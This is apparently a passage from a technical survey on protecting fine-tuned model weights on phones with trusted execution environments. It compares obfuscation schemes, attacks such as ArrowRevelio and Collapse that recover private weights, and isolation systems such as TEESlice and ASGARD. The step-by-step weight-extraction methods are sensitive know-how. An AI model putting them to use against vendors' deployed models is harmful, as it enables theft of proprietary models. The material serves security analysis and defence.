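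4. For each matched pair, it estimates the scale and the amount of mask, then subtracts the mask from the released column and divides by the scale.

In the small example, v lies along the third axis. Removing the third entry from each released column leaves (−1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the public columns become roughly (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The attacker can now see the order and compare lengths to get the scales 1, 2 and 3. For the released column (2, 0, 34), twice the public column would have a third entry of about 4, so the attacker attributes the other 30 to the mask. Subtracting 30 from the third entry and dividing the column by 2 gives the private column (1, 0, 2).

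The accuracy of the first step depends on how strongly the mask stands out. Let λ be the strength of the mask, equal to |v|² times the sum of (qᵢ − q̄)², where q̄ is the average multiple. Let δ be the largest effect of everything else in the matrix. The angle θ between the estimated and true directions then satisfies

sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ

Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, δ/λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so the bound gets tighter for wider layers. In the three classification models they tested, δ/λ was always below 0.0006, which guarantees an error of less than 2 degrees. The actual error never exceeded 0.032 degrees.

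They ran the whole attack on six combinations of model and task. The table covers the four with a standard accuracy measure. Kvasir-SEG is a set of medical images in which the model outlines polyps, and its scores measure how much the predicted outline overlaps the correct one. Agreement is how closely the recovered model's outputs match the private model's.

| Model and task | Columns matched | Private model's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement |
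|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The other two models were fine-tuned from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, one for jewellery and one for emoji. ArrowRevelio matched 100.00% of their columns. The recovered emoji model produced the same main subjects as the private one but got some details wrong, such as accessories and backgrounds. These images are weaker evidence of a successful copy than the classification results.

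ArrowRevelio does not query the model or use any task data, whereas ArrowMatch needs labelled examples to adjust the column lengths. On BERT-Base, ArrowRevelio took 11.5 seconds and worked perfectly, even though every layer met the conditions Wang and colleagues had set for the errors. Liu and colleagues also built an artificial private model by adding Gaussian differences to the public ViT-Base weights, and the attack still matched 99.91% of its columns.

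The attack requires the correct checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues replaced the original GPT-2 checkpoint with a separately trained model of the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns. The recovered model scored 51.83% on SST-2, about the same as guessing. However, an attacker can tell which checkpoint is correct by comparing each column's best match with its second-best. The average gap in similarity was 0.80 for the correct checkpoint and 0.01 for the other.

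### Raising the rank

A defender could use several shared directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base and SST-2 with masks of up to rank 512. The attacker does not need to know the rank in advance. SVD gives one singular value for each direction, and the attack estimates the rank from the largest drop between consecutive values. This gave the correct rank in all 72 layers at every rank tested.

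Some of BERT-Base's matrices are not square, so the formula for the number of multiplications needs a small adjustment. For a matrix with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, a rank-r correction takes r(d₁ + d₂) multiplications per row of input, and the product itself takes d₁d₂. Each block of BERT-Base has four matrices of 768 × 768 and two larger ones with sides of 768 and 3,072. The correction takes as many multiplications as the product at rank 384 for the square matrices, at about rank 614 for the larger ones, and at rank 512 for the model as a whole.

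| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with private model | Correction cost, all 72 matrices | Correction cost, 768 × 768 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% | 17% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% | 33% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% | 67% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% | 133% |

The cost columns give the TEE's correction work as a share of the arithmetic for the matrix products. They count operations, so running times would depend on the device.

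At rank 512, the recovered model agrees with the private one 48.05% of the time on SST-2, which is no better than chance because the task has only two possible answers. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would to compute all 72 products itself, so there is no reason to use the graphics processor. At rank 64, the TEE already does an eighth of that arithmetic, and the recovered model still agrees with the private one more than 95% of the time.

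The attack can still match the columns at high ranks because even a rank-512 mask leaves 256 of the 768 directions unchanged. However, it cannot recover the fine-tuning changes in the masked directions. In the small example, if the third entry were 2.1 in the private model and 2 in the public one, the attacker would attribute the difference to the mask and keep the public value. At rank 512, the recovered columns keep the public values in two thirds of their directions.

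The agreement figures may make high-rank masks look safer than they are. An attacker in this field usually has some labelled data and could use it to fine-tune the partly recovered model. Liu and colleagues used no labelled data and did not test this. They also did not attack LoRO, so their results don't directly show how secure it is. However, LoRO's masks do lie in a limited set of directions, and an attacker would not have to work out the order or scales of the columns unless LoRO also reorders or rescales them.

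Another option is to add noise that is not low-rank. Cohen and colleagues describe MOSAIC's scheme as combining low-rank factors with additional noise, with security that depends on a computational hardness assumption. With this noise, the TEE can recover the result only approximately.

### Reused noise

A layer with a low-rank mask still needs a one-time pad to hide its input, and calculating the effect of a fresh pad takes mn² multiplications, however low the mask's rank. The figure of 2mnr therefore covers the TEE's work only if the TEE has prepared the pads in advance.

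Saini and colleagues measured how much fresh pads slowed LLaMA-3 8B in their system modelled on TransLinkGuard. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds to appear with fresh pads and 3.61 seconds when the TEE instead mixed its pads from ten stored noise vectors. With eight prompts at once, the system produced 0.5 tokens per second with fresh pads and 18.6 with mixed ones.

They broke the faster method in February 2026. Its noise stays within the directions of the stored vectors, just as ArrowCloak's masks all lie along v. The attacker finds those directions by sending zeros as input, which makes the TEE return only disguised noise.

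The attack failed completely with fewer than K noise samples, where K is the number of stored vectors, but recovered the secret order every time with K samples. An attacker who does not know K can keep collecting samples until new ones are linear combinations of those already collected. Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time increased the number of samples needed but did not prevent the attack.

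Single-use pads avoid the flaw, but the TEE's memory limits how many it can store. The earlier estimate of 56 tokens of LLaMA-3 8B output assumed a TEE with 128 megabytes. Saini and colleagues put the typical memory of Arm TrustZone at 16 to 64 megabytes, which would hold enough pads for 7 to 28 tokens.

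## Mixing weights together, and the limits of combining schemes

ShadowNet combined noise with shuffled filters, and the attack in *No Privacy Left Outside* separated the two. ArrowCloak later combined a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation, and a single attack undid all three. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that longer combinations of these operations produce no new kind of obfuscation.

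### One formula for every combination

Zhou and colleagues considered sequences of four operations: adding a sparse mask S, adding a low-rank mask L, scaling the columns by D and reordering them by Π. A sequence can repeat operations and use them in any order, as long as undoing it costs the TEE much less than computing the layer. Every such sequence gives the same result as one formula:

(W + S + L)DΠ

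The proof simplifies a sequence in four steps, much like an expression in school algebra:

1. **Move the masks outside.** Masking and then scaling gives the same result as scaling and then adding a scaled mask: (W + L)D = WD + LD. Scaling or reordering a mask's columns doesn't raise its rank or add non-zero entries, so the new mask is still cheap to remove.
2. **Merge the scalings and permutations.** Two scalings in a row equal one scaling, and two permutations equal one permutation. A permutation can also trade places with a scaling if the defender reorders the scaling factors to match.
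3. **Merge the masks.** Two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of their ranks. Two sparse masks add up to one with at most their combined number of non-zero entries.
4. **Move the masks back inside.** Undoing the scaling and permutation on the merged masks gives S and L.

For example, take the small layer W with rows (3, 1) and (0, 4). The defender swaps the columns, multiplies them by 2 and 5, adds 10 to the top right entry and swaps the columns back. The result has rows (25, 2) and (0, 8). The defender could have reached the same result in two steps, by adding 2 to the top left entry of W and then multiplying the columns by 5 and 2.

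According to Zhou and colleagues, seven published schemes fit the formula. Six, including NNSplitter, LoRO and TransLinkGuard, use one operation each, and only ArrowCloak combines several. The formula does not cover every low-overhead combination, because it changes only the columns of a matrix (or only the rows, if the matrix is transposed). For example, it excludes reordering both the rows and the columns of the same matrix, which would add little overhead for the TEE.

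### Why the combination still leaks

In the combined form, each released column is still an altered copy of exactly one private column. Scaling and permutation do not change the column's direction, the sparse mask changes a few of its entries, and a mask of rank r changes it only within r directions. A rank-2 mask on a BERT-Base layer, for example, leaves the other 766 directions unchanged. An attacker can therefore remove the operations one at a time.

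Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, assumes the usual attacker, who has the public checkpoint and 1% of the training data. It also assumes that the attacker has recorded at least four disguised versions of the same weights, each made with a different key. In the main version of the attack, the TEE changes the low-rank mask, the scales and the order each time but keeps the sparse mask the same.

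In the first stage, the attacker works out which columns correspond in different versions. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker combines 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 columns contain only 36 independent directions, of which 32 come from the private columns and two from each mask. If one column differs, there are 37. The attacker can use this count to calculate how many private columns the two sets share.

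The attacker starts with random sets of columns, swaps one column at a time, and keeps the swaps that increase the overlap. Once the sets match, the attacker finds which columns belong together by removing one from each set. If the two removed columns are a pair, the remaining columns still match. The attacker then adds the rest of the layer's columns one by one.

The second stage removes the low-rank masks. The attacker takes two versions and picks two separate groups of columns. Each group spans a space containing the mask directions and the group's own private columns. The two spaces share only the mask directions. A second pair of versions has different mask directions but the same private columns, so the attacker can solve linear equations for the mask's share of each column and subtract it.

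The third stage uses methods described in earlier sections. The attacker matches the columns to the checkpoint by cosine similarity, replaces suspicious weights with public ones, estimates the scales and fine-tunes the result.

### What changing the keys gives away

The first two stages of Collapse use only the different versions, without the checkpoint or labelled data. Liu and colleagues' ArrowRevelio attack works from a single version, but it has to keep the public values in the directions that the mask covers. Collapse can recover the private values in those directions too, because other versions' masks leave them exposed.

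A TEE that changes its keys to improve security therefore gives this attack the extra information it needs. Saini and colleagues' attack on reused noise also depended on collecting enough samples. But keeping the keys fixed doesn't solve the problem, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

Changing the sparse mask as well may not help. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant of Collapse that repeats the counting test on small random sets of rows, where an altered weight shows up as an extra direction, but they give no measurements for it.

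Raising the rank r should eventually stop the second stage, because its stated conditions require 6r independent directions. A layer with 768 rows has at most 768, so it can meet those conditions only up to rank 128. Zhou and colleagues used rank 2 for BERT-Base.

The table gives Collapse's average results over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Operations | Average surrogate accuracy |
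|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | 90.33% |
| Full combination | All four | 89.97% |
| White-box bound | None | 91.11% |
| Black-box reference | Weights not used | 62.51% |

Using all four operations instead of one lowered the surrogates' accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, out of a possible 28.6. Each setting had only one run, so that difference may be due to chance. In a closer check on BERT-Base, averaged over three runs, the attack aligned all of the columns and recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity.

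Collapse looks for directions that the columns share, which the MSP attack does not do. Against LoRO, Collapse brought the surrogates within half a point of the white-box bound. The test covered LoRO's change to the weights but not the rest of its system.

### Blending columns and rows

To stop Collapse, Zhou and colleagues proposed an extension in which each released column combines two private ones. The defender pairs up the columns at random. For a pair u and v, the defender draws two secret numbers, α and β, and releases these columns:

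u + βv and αu + (1 + αβ)v

In the small layer, u is (3, 0), v is (1, 4), the input is (1, 2) and the correct output is (3, 9). With α = 2 and β = 3, the released columns are (6, 12) and (13, 28), and the graphics processor returns (30, 69). The TEE computes 7 × 30 − 3 × 69 = 3 and 69 − 2 × 30 = 9, which is the correct output.

The extension blends rows in the same way. If M_X and M_W are the secret matrices that do the blending, the TEE sends out the input as XM_X and releases the weights as

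M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W

M_X and its inverse cancel in the product. The TEE then undoes M_W and subtracts what remains of the masks.

Blending is slower than the older operations. On a BERT-Base layer, the TEE took 11.61 milliseconds to undo it, almost three times as long as undoing a permutation. But over a whole transformer block, the extension and ArrowCloak took about the same time (903 and 923 milliseconds), because both spent most of it moving data and recovering outputs.

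### How strong the evidence for blending is

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse against the extension on nine combinations of model and task. The surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy, or 1.00 times the black-box reference. For the best earlier scheme in each case, the average was 1.46 times the reference.

The ratio varied widely between individual results. It was 0.78 for both ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 and BERT-Base on MNLI, but 1.31 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2. When the ratio is below 1.00, the attacker could train from the checkpoint instead. Counting those ratios as 1.00 raises the average to about 1.06.

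The 1.31 may exaggerate the leak because the black-box reference in that case was 51.17%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The larger Qwen model reached 69.53% on the same task, so a poor training run could explain the low reference. The surrogate's 66.94% was still 27 points below the white-box bound.

A bigger weakness in the evidence is that Zhou and colleagues used Collapse unchanged. It looks for one public column to match each released column, so it is bound to perform poorly when every released column combines two. They acknowledge this, claim no general security for the extension, and leave adapted attacks to future work.

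Blending columns would probably not be enough to stop an adapted attack. The sum of two unrelated columns of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, while the nearest wrong column in the ArrowMatch experiments had a similarity of about 0.20. An attacker could therefore look for the two best matches instead of one.

Blending rows makes this harder because it changes the entries within each column. But the attacker can still relate the released matrix E to the public checkpoint P. If we ignore the masks and the changes from fine-tuning, M_X·E = P·M_W. For a BERT-Base layer, this gives 589,824 equations, while the blending matrices M_X and M_W have only about 3,072 non-zero entries in total. The attacker would still have to find where those entries are, and it is not known how hard that is.

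### What a "security boundary" measures

Zhou and colleagues call (W + S + L)DΠ the security boundary of the four operations and describe it as the most secure scheme they allow. They define it this way because, with suitable choices of S, L, D and Π, the formula reproduces every practical combination of the operations. That definition does not measure how hard the scheme is to attack. For example, with no masks, all scales equal to 1 and the columns in their original order, the formula releases W itself.

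The formula is more useful for showing that schemes are weak. An attack that works across a range of settings defeats every scheme within that range, so researchers don't have to attack each one separately. The attack may fail outside that range. ArrowRevelio's copies, for instance, became much less faithful as the mask's rank rose, even though the formula stayed the same.

Under a separate theorem in the paper, a combination is no easier to attack than either of its parts if someone who sees the output of one part could simulate the output of the whole. This guarantees little when the parts are weak. Collapse defeated each of the four operations alone, and then all four together.

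For the extension, the boundary also depends on how many rounds of blending the defender uses. The proof treats several rounds as one sparse blending matrix, because the number of rounds stays fixed however wide the layer is. This is misleading at realistic widths, where ten rounds make the combined matrix dense. Each round of pairing can double the number of private columns mixed into a released column, so ten rounds can mix up to 1,024, more than the 768 in a BERT-Base layer.

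The TEE can still undo the rounds one at a time, using about 20 multiplications per output number instead of 768. Moving the data would take longer than the arithmetic. At 11.61 milliseconds per round, ten rounds would take about 116 milliseconds per layer.

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, uses a related form of repeated blending for language models. It mixes small groups of weight vectors using random permutations and Householder matrices, which act like mirror reflections and are their own inverses. The disguised data pass through several layers before returning to the TEE. SLIM ran up to 13.80 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes.

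Another, quite different kind of mask could hide every weight without requiring the TEE to do a full matrix product. It would use the matrices from *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2026), which look random but which someone with a secret can multiply quickly. Their security depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise, a problem related to LWE, is hard. That problem is usually stated for finite fields, so a network's weights would first need converting to whole numbers.

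Stronger masks can also require a lot of memory. MOSAIC, which adds further noise to low-rank masks, needed about 290 gigabytes for its masked weights in a test reported in *Maverick* (2026). These filled three data-centre graphics processors, so this configuration is far too large for a phone.

### Blending convolution kernels

Convolving an image with the sum of two kernels (filters) gives the sum of the two separate results. The graphics processor can therefore work with blended kernels, and the TEE can separate the results afterwards.

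In *GroupCover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that weak randomness in earlier schemes let an attacker recover about 97% of the private model. Their scheme, also called GroupCover, divides a layer's kernels into groups and blends the kernels within each group so that they hide one another. The TEE then reconstructs the real outputs, as Huang and colleagues describe. Undoing a blend of g kernels takes about g multiplications per output value, so larger groups hide more but require more computation.

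Zhang and colleagues report that GroupCover protects a model about as well as keeping the whole model hidden, and more than three times as well as existing schemes. It added 19% overhead compared with an unprotected model, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues did not attack GroupCover, but they point out a possible weakness. GroupCover groups kernels by the distances between them, not at random. Fine-tuning usually changes those distances very little, so an attacker could apply the same grouping to the public checkpoint and guess which kernels belong together. The attacker would then only need to find the blending coefficients within each small group.

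ConvShatter, which Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, designed as a faster alternative, hides kernels in four steps:

1. The defender creates a few shared kernels P₁ to P_K and secret coefficients α₁ to α_K.
2. The defender subtracts the blend α₁P₁ + … + α_KP_K from every private kernel in the layer.
3. The defender adds decoy kernels and shuffles the order of the kernels and of their input channels.
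4. The graphics processor applies all the released kernels to the input. The TEE ignores the decoys, blends the results from the shared kernels, adds this to each of the other results and restores the order.

A one-time pad hides the data. The TEE calculates the blend of the shared results only once per layer, which keeps the correction cheap.

For example, suppose two private kernels are (4, 1) and (2, 5), the shared kernel is (3, 2), and its coefficient is 2. The attacker sees (−2, −3) and (−4, 1) in place of the private kernels, along with the shared kernel. For an input of (1, 2), the three visible kernels give −8, −2 and 7. The TEE adds 2 × 7 = 14 to the first two results to get the correct outputs, 6 and 12.

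Reusing the blend seems to undo much of the protection. Subtracting one released kernel from the other gives (2, −4), exactly the difference between the private kernels, because the secret part cancels. An attacker could compare such differences with those in the public checkpoint. The shuffling would complicate this, but the published algorithm puts the channels of every kernel in a layer in the same secret order and leaves the pattern of weights within each channel unchanged.

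Zheng and colleagues also give a more general formula in which each kernel has its own coefficients, so the blend no longer cancels. But it still lies in the directions of the shared kernels, which are among the kernels released to the attacker. The attacker therefore already has the kind of directions that ArrowRevelio has to estimate.

Zheng and colleagues report that the best existing attacks did no better than random guessing against ConvShatter. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their attacker has up to 10% of the training data and would normally beat random guessing by ignoring the released kernels and fine-tuning a public model. The abstract also mentions a 16% reduction in overhead compared with similar schemes, but that number is unreliable because it appears beside a drafting note to supply the actual value.

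### Transforming the whole network

A TEE that has to correct every layer can support only limited blending. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2025) avoids those corrections by having each layer cancel the previous layer's mixing and add its own. The TEE draws a random invertible matrix Q for each boundary between layers and releases the first layer's weights as Q₀⁻¹W₁Q₁, the second layer's as Q₁⁻¹W₂Q₂, and so on.

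In the small layer, suppose Q₀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and Q₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The released weights then have rows (3, 0) and (4, 4). The TEE turns the input (1, 2) into (1, 3), and the graphics processor returns (15, 12), which is the correct output (3, 9) multiplied by Q₁. If another linear layer followed, the graphics processor could pass (15, 12) directly to it.

Activation functions such as ReLU act on each number separately, so they do not work on mixed data. Before each activation function, Amulet converts the mixing into a secret reordering, which does not affect such functions. It also hides the real values by replacing each number with several copies multiplied by random positive factors. ReLU preserves these factors, and Amulet can restore the mixing afterwards. GELU does not preserve them, so Amulet includes one unscaled copy of each value among the others. With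 GELU, the attacker can therefore see the real intermediate values, but in a secret order.

The TEE therefore handles only the input and the final output. Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on twelve networks, from AlexNet to GPT-2 XL, using a laptop with Intel SGX. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it did without protection, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything inside the TEE. Amulet did not change the predicted classes.

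The main drawback is storage, because every activation function needs several extra matrices. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 megabytes, and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677. Each inference also needs fresh random material, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2 model. The device can prepare this material while idle, but a program that generates text runs the network once for every token and could quickly use up the supply.

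Mao and colleagues claim that the released weights contain no information about the private ones, but their proof shows only that every candidate W is possible, not that all are equally likely. The proof relies on the fact that some pair of mixing matrices connects any released matrix to any candidate. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, and the released value is w·q₁/q₀, where q₀ and q₁ are random numbers between −1 and 1. Making w a thousand times larger makes the typical released value a thousand times larger, so the attacker learns something about w.

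An attacker can learn more by combining matrices. In an attention block, Amulet releases the value weights as N⁻¹W_vS and the output weights as S⁻¹W_oN. Multiplying the two cancels S and gives N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N, which has the same eigenvalues as the private product W_vW_o. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn.

The public checkpoint might then help an attacker find N. If A is W_vW_o and B is the product the attacker has calculated, then AN = NB. Replacing A with its public counterpart gives approximate linear equations for N, and every attention head in the block provides another set with the same N. Mao and colleagues did not test this attack, and their security experiments compared only the statistics of the released and original weights. The changes from fine-tuning might make the estimate of N too rough to use, but the proof does not rule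 the attack out, because it covers each layer's weights only separately.

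## Keeping the private part of the model inside the TEE

Obfuscation gives the attacker the private weights in disguised form, so a new attack can expose them years after the model ships. The alternative is to isolate the whole model, or only its private part, in a TEE, where the attacker cannot read it. To be worth using, obfuscation has to be faster than isolation or work on devices where isolation is unavailable.

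### Running everything in a processor's TEE

Li and colleagues, who developed TEESlice, say running a whole network inside a TEE can slow it by up to 50 times. Xiong and colleagues measured a 112-fold slowdown in their tests of LoRO, and the results for Amulet imply a slowdown of about 22 to 43 times. The slowdown depends on the model and the hardware.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem on phones to the design of Arm TrustZone, which makes a fixed split of memory and other hardware between a protected side and an ordinary side. Manufacturers leave most of the hardware on the ordinary side, where every app can use it. The protected side typically gets 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no accelerator (a graphics processor or a chip built for neural networks). BERT-Base's 110 million weights take up 440 megabytes at four bytes each, so the TEE would have to load them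 in pieces for every input and multiply them on an ordinary processor core.

Two research systems, GPUReplay and StrongBox, give TrustZone access to an accelerator. GPUReplay can only repeat computations it has already recorded. StrongBox can run new ones, but it requires substantial changes to the secure monitor, the phone's most privileged software, which is usually proprietary.

### Shielding chosen layers

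Early partition schemes took a finished model and moved some of its layers into the TEE. DarkneTZ, from 2020, keeps a network's last layers in TrustZone and leaves the earlier ones outside, unobfuscated. It protects the last layers because they are the most vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Li and colleagues reviewed schemes published between 2018 and 2023 and sorted them into five groups by what they shield: the deep layers (as DarkneTZ does), the shallow layers, the intermediate layers, the non-linear layers or the largest weights (as Magnitude does). The schemes' designers had shown that an attacker who retrained the exposed part did little better than one who could only query the model, but had not thoroughly tested an attacker who also had a public checkpoint.

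Li and colleagues ran that test on one scheme from each group. The attack is the same as the one on Magnitude, except that the attacker fills in whole layers instead of single weights. If the TEE holds the last two of twelve layers, the attacker uses the last two layers of the public checkpoint in their place. Before any training, the attacker's copy has ten exact layers and two that are close to the private ones.

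The surrogates were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the black-box reference, compared with 4.57 times with no protection. The best of the five schemes removed about a fifth of the attacker's advantage over that reference. Membership inference attacks were 1.16 to 1.36 times as accurate as the reference, compared with 1.37 times with no protection.

Shielding more of the network helps, but the right amount differs for each combination of model and dataset. An owner would have to find it by attacking many versions of the model, which Li and colleagues consider too much work. They attribute the problem to dividing the model after fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the network and may leave no public part to release.

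### Training the private part separately

TEESlice divides the model before training it. The owner takes a public model as the backbone and never changes its weights, then attaches small private pieces, called slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. On the device, the backbone runs on the graphics processor and the slices run in the TEE.

The slices have to be small enough for the TEE but large enough to learn the task. TEESlice first trains large slices, then shrinks them as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a set limit.

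For language models, the method works with LoRA. If P is the public matrix and the small addition that LoRA trains is ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns, the private layer is W = P + ABᵀ and its output is

XW = XP + (XA)Bᵀ

The graphics processor computes XP, and the TEE computes the second term and adds it. In the small layer used in earlier sections, W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), X is (1, 2) and the correct result is (3, 9). Suppose the public matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 4), A is the column (2, 1) and B is the column (1, 0). The graphics processor returns (−1, 9). The TEE computes XA = 4, multiplies B by 4 to get (4, 0), and adds this to (−1, 9) to get (3, 9).

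This takes the same arithmetic as removing a low-rank mask, but the released matrix is P, which anyone can download, so studying it reveals nothing about the private training. A masked matrix, by contrast, is W plus a term the attacker can try to subtract.

The data passing between the two processors still needs one-time pads, with the same preparation and storage costs as in the obfuscation schemes.

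In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on TEESlice did no better than attacks on a model held entirely in the TEE, and having the backbone did not help the attacker. TEESlice required about a tenth as much computation in the TEE as other partition schemes needed for the same protection. A statistical comparison found no difference in accuracy between the protected models and ordinary ones.

The main limitation is that the owner has to plan for this approach before training. A model whose weights have all changed during fine-tuning needs retraining, and a model trained from scratch has no public backbone to release.

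*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce the time that the LoRA version spends on communication. If every layer has an adapter (the LoRA addition) in the TEE, data has to cross the TEE boundary at every layer. AegisGuard keeps in the TEE only the adapters that matter most for model stealing and runs the others on the graphics processor. It adds random noise to the adapters during training and uses reinforcement learning to rank them by their effect on theft. It then prunes the shielded adapters, which reduces their size and the amount of data they exchange.

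AegisGuard cut latency by a factor of 2 to 3 and the TEE's memory use by a factor of 4 compared with earlier partition methods. Surrogates reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held every adapter. However, some adapters trained on private data are now readable outside the TEE. As with layer shielding, the evidence that this is safe comes from the attacks that were tried, in this case by Wang and colleagues. TEESlice, by contrast, releases no private weights for an attacker to study.

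### Isolating the whole model in a virtual machine

Moon and colleagues found a way to protect a whole model and still use the accelerator. Their system, ASGARD, relies on a hypervisor, a small program with more privileges than the operating system. The hypervisor can create a protected virtual machine, a separate system whose memory the main operating system cannot read. ASGARD extends pKVM, the hypervisor in Android, as follows:

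1. When the device starts, a secure boot process verifies the hypervisor. The hypervisor then takes control of the tables that determine which memory the processor and each attached chip can reach.
2. The virtual machine starts and uses a key tied to the device to prove to the model's owner that it is genuine. This step, called attestation, works only if the device is still locked to the manufacturer's software.
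3. The owner sends the model over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine encrypts it again before saving it to ordinary storage.
4. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole use of the neural processor. It resets that processor before anyone else can use it, so that no weights stay behind.
5. An app sends an input to the virtual machine and gets back only the final answer.

ASGARD needs no masks or one-time pads because the weights and intermediate results never leave the protected area. Moon and colleagues built it on the RK3588S, a commercial Arm chip with a neural processor. MobileNetV1, a compact image network, took 2.01% longer to run with ASGARD than without protection, including the time to hand over the neural processor. It ran 4.33 times as fast with ASGARD as with a simulated version of ShadowNet.

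Most of ASGARD's overhead comes from interruptions that make the device leave the virtual machine and return. When the neural processor reaches an operation it does not support, it signals the main processor to run it, and that signal has to go through the main operating system first, outside the virtual machine. ASGARD reduces the number of exits by grouping unsupported operations that do not depend on one another. The table shows the effect on six networks, with overhead measured against the unprotected network.

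| Network | Exits, usual order | Exits, grouped | Overhead, usual order | Overhead, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | 2.62% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

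These networks are small. The decoder produced one step of text from 16 tokens, and each virtual machine had 512 megabytes of memory. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so the results don't show how well ASGARD would run a model that large.

ASGARD also protects only against software attacks. *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara et al., 2026) argues that Android's protected virtual machines fall short of a true TEE partly for this reason. Phone makers may leave memory encryption off for this part of the system, because it slows the system and uses power, and some components may not support it. Someone with the right equipment could then read the weights from the memory chips or the wires leading to them. Even with encryption on, the virtual machines share one key with the main operating system. A single bug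 in the hypervisor could also expose every virtual machine.

This matters more for model theft than for many other uses, since the attacker usually owns the phone and can open it.

### What devices offer in late 2026

Ordinary Android phones already support protected virtual machines. Google introduced the framework for them in Android 13, in August 2022. *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026) used it on a Pixel 7 Pro to protect app makers' own models. App makers have few other options, because phone vendors are reluctant to let outside developers run code in TrustZone.

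Moving an existing app into a virtual machine takes work because the app's Java code has to stay outside. Farina and colleagues found that about 36% of the compiled functions in TensorFlow Lite exchange data with that code. AnBridge forwards those exchanges automatically. One of the test apps protected a food classifier of only 146 kilobytes. Farina and colleagues found no published examples of apps that use the framework.

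Google (2026) reports that pKVM has achieved SESIP Level 5 certification, which it says indicates resistance to highly skilled and well-funded attackers. This should ease concerns about bugs in the hypervisor, but pKVM does not encrypt the phone's memory.

Access to an accelerator is less common. In early 2025, Moon and colleagues observed that existing systems for protected virtual machines on mobile devices either covered only the main processor, lacked a complete design for sharing other hardware, or did not support older chips. ASGARD, a research prototype, overcame these limitations on one chip.

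In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a system for running AI services inside a protected virtual machine. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, present it as a way to protect the user's personal data, such as messages and calendar entries, even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. Several services, including databases and AI agents, can share the virtual machine. Running large models there depends on "future integrations with AICore". According to Google's *About Android AICore*, AICore is the Android service that manages large AI models on the phone, such as Gemini Nano.

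AISeal could eventually hide a vendor's model too, because the operating system could not read weights inside the virtual machine. But if the model reached the phone as a readable file, an attacker could copy it before it entered the virtual machine. The vendor would have to encrypt the model and release the key only after attestation, as ASGARD does. Ang and Jiang's stated goal, protecting personal data, does not require this step.

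Some graphics processors have their own TEE, but they are built for data centres. Zhou and colleagues, who cite Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell designs as examples, wrote in September 2026 that many consumer devices still lack this protection. Price is one reason. In June 2024, Li and colleagues put a Hopper H100 at about $30,000 and an RTX 4090, a consumer card without a TEE, at under $2,000.

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) may bring stronger isolation to phones. It checks every memory access against a table that only the firmware can change, and it can encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. A research design called ACAI extends CCA to accelerators. Kuhne and colleagues published an Android version in June 2026, but they had no hardware with CCA, so they tested it on a simulator and an older board.

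### Where the time goes

Zhou and colleagues timed each phase of the work for one protected block of BERT-Base, which has a self-attention part and a feed-forward part. The next table shows each phase's total time across both parts, rounded to the nearest millisecond.

| Scheme | Disguising | Graphics processor | Data transfer | Recovery in the TEE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 67 | 6 | 390 | 461 | 923 |
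| All four older operations | 62 | 5 | 321 | 467 | 856 |
| Extension with blending | 139 | 5 | 312 | 447 | 903 |

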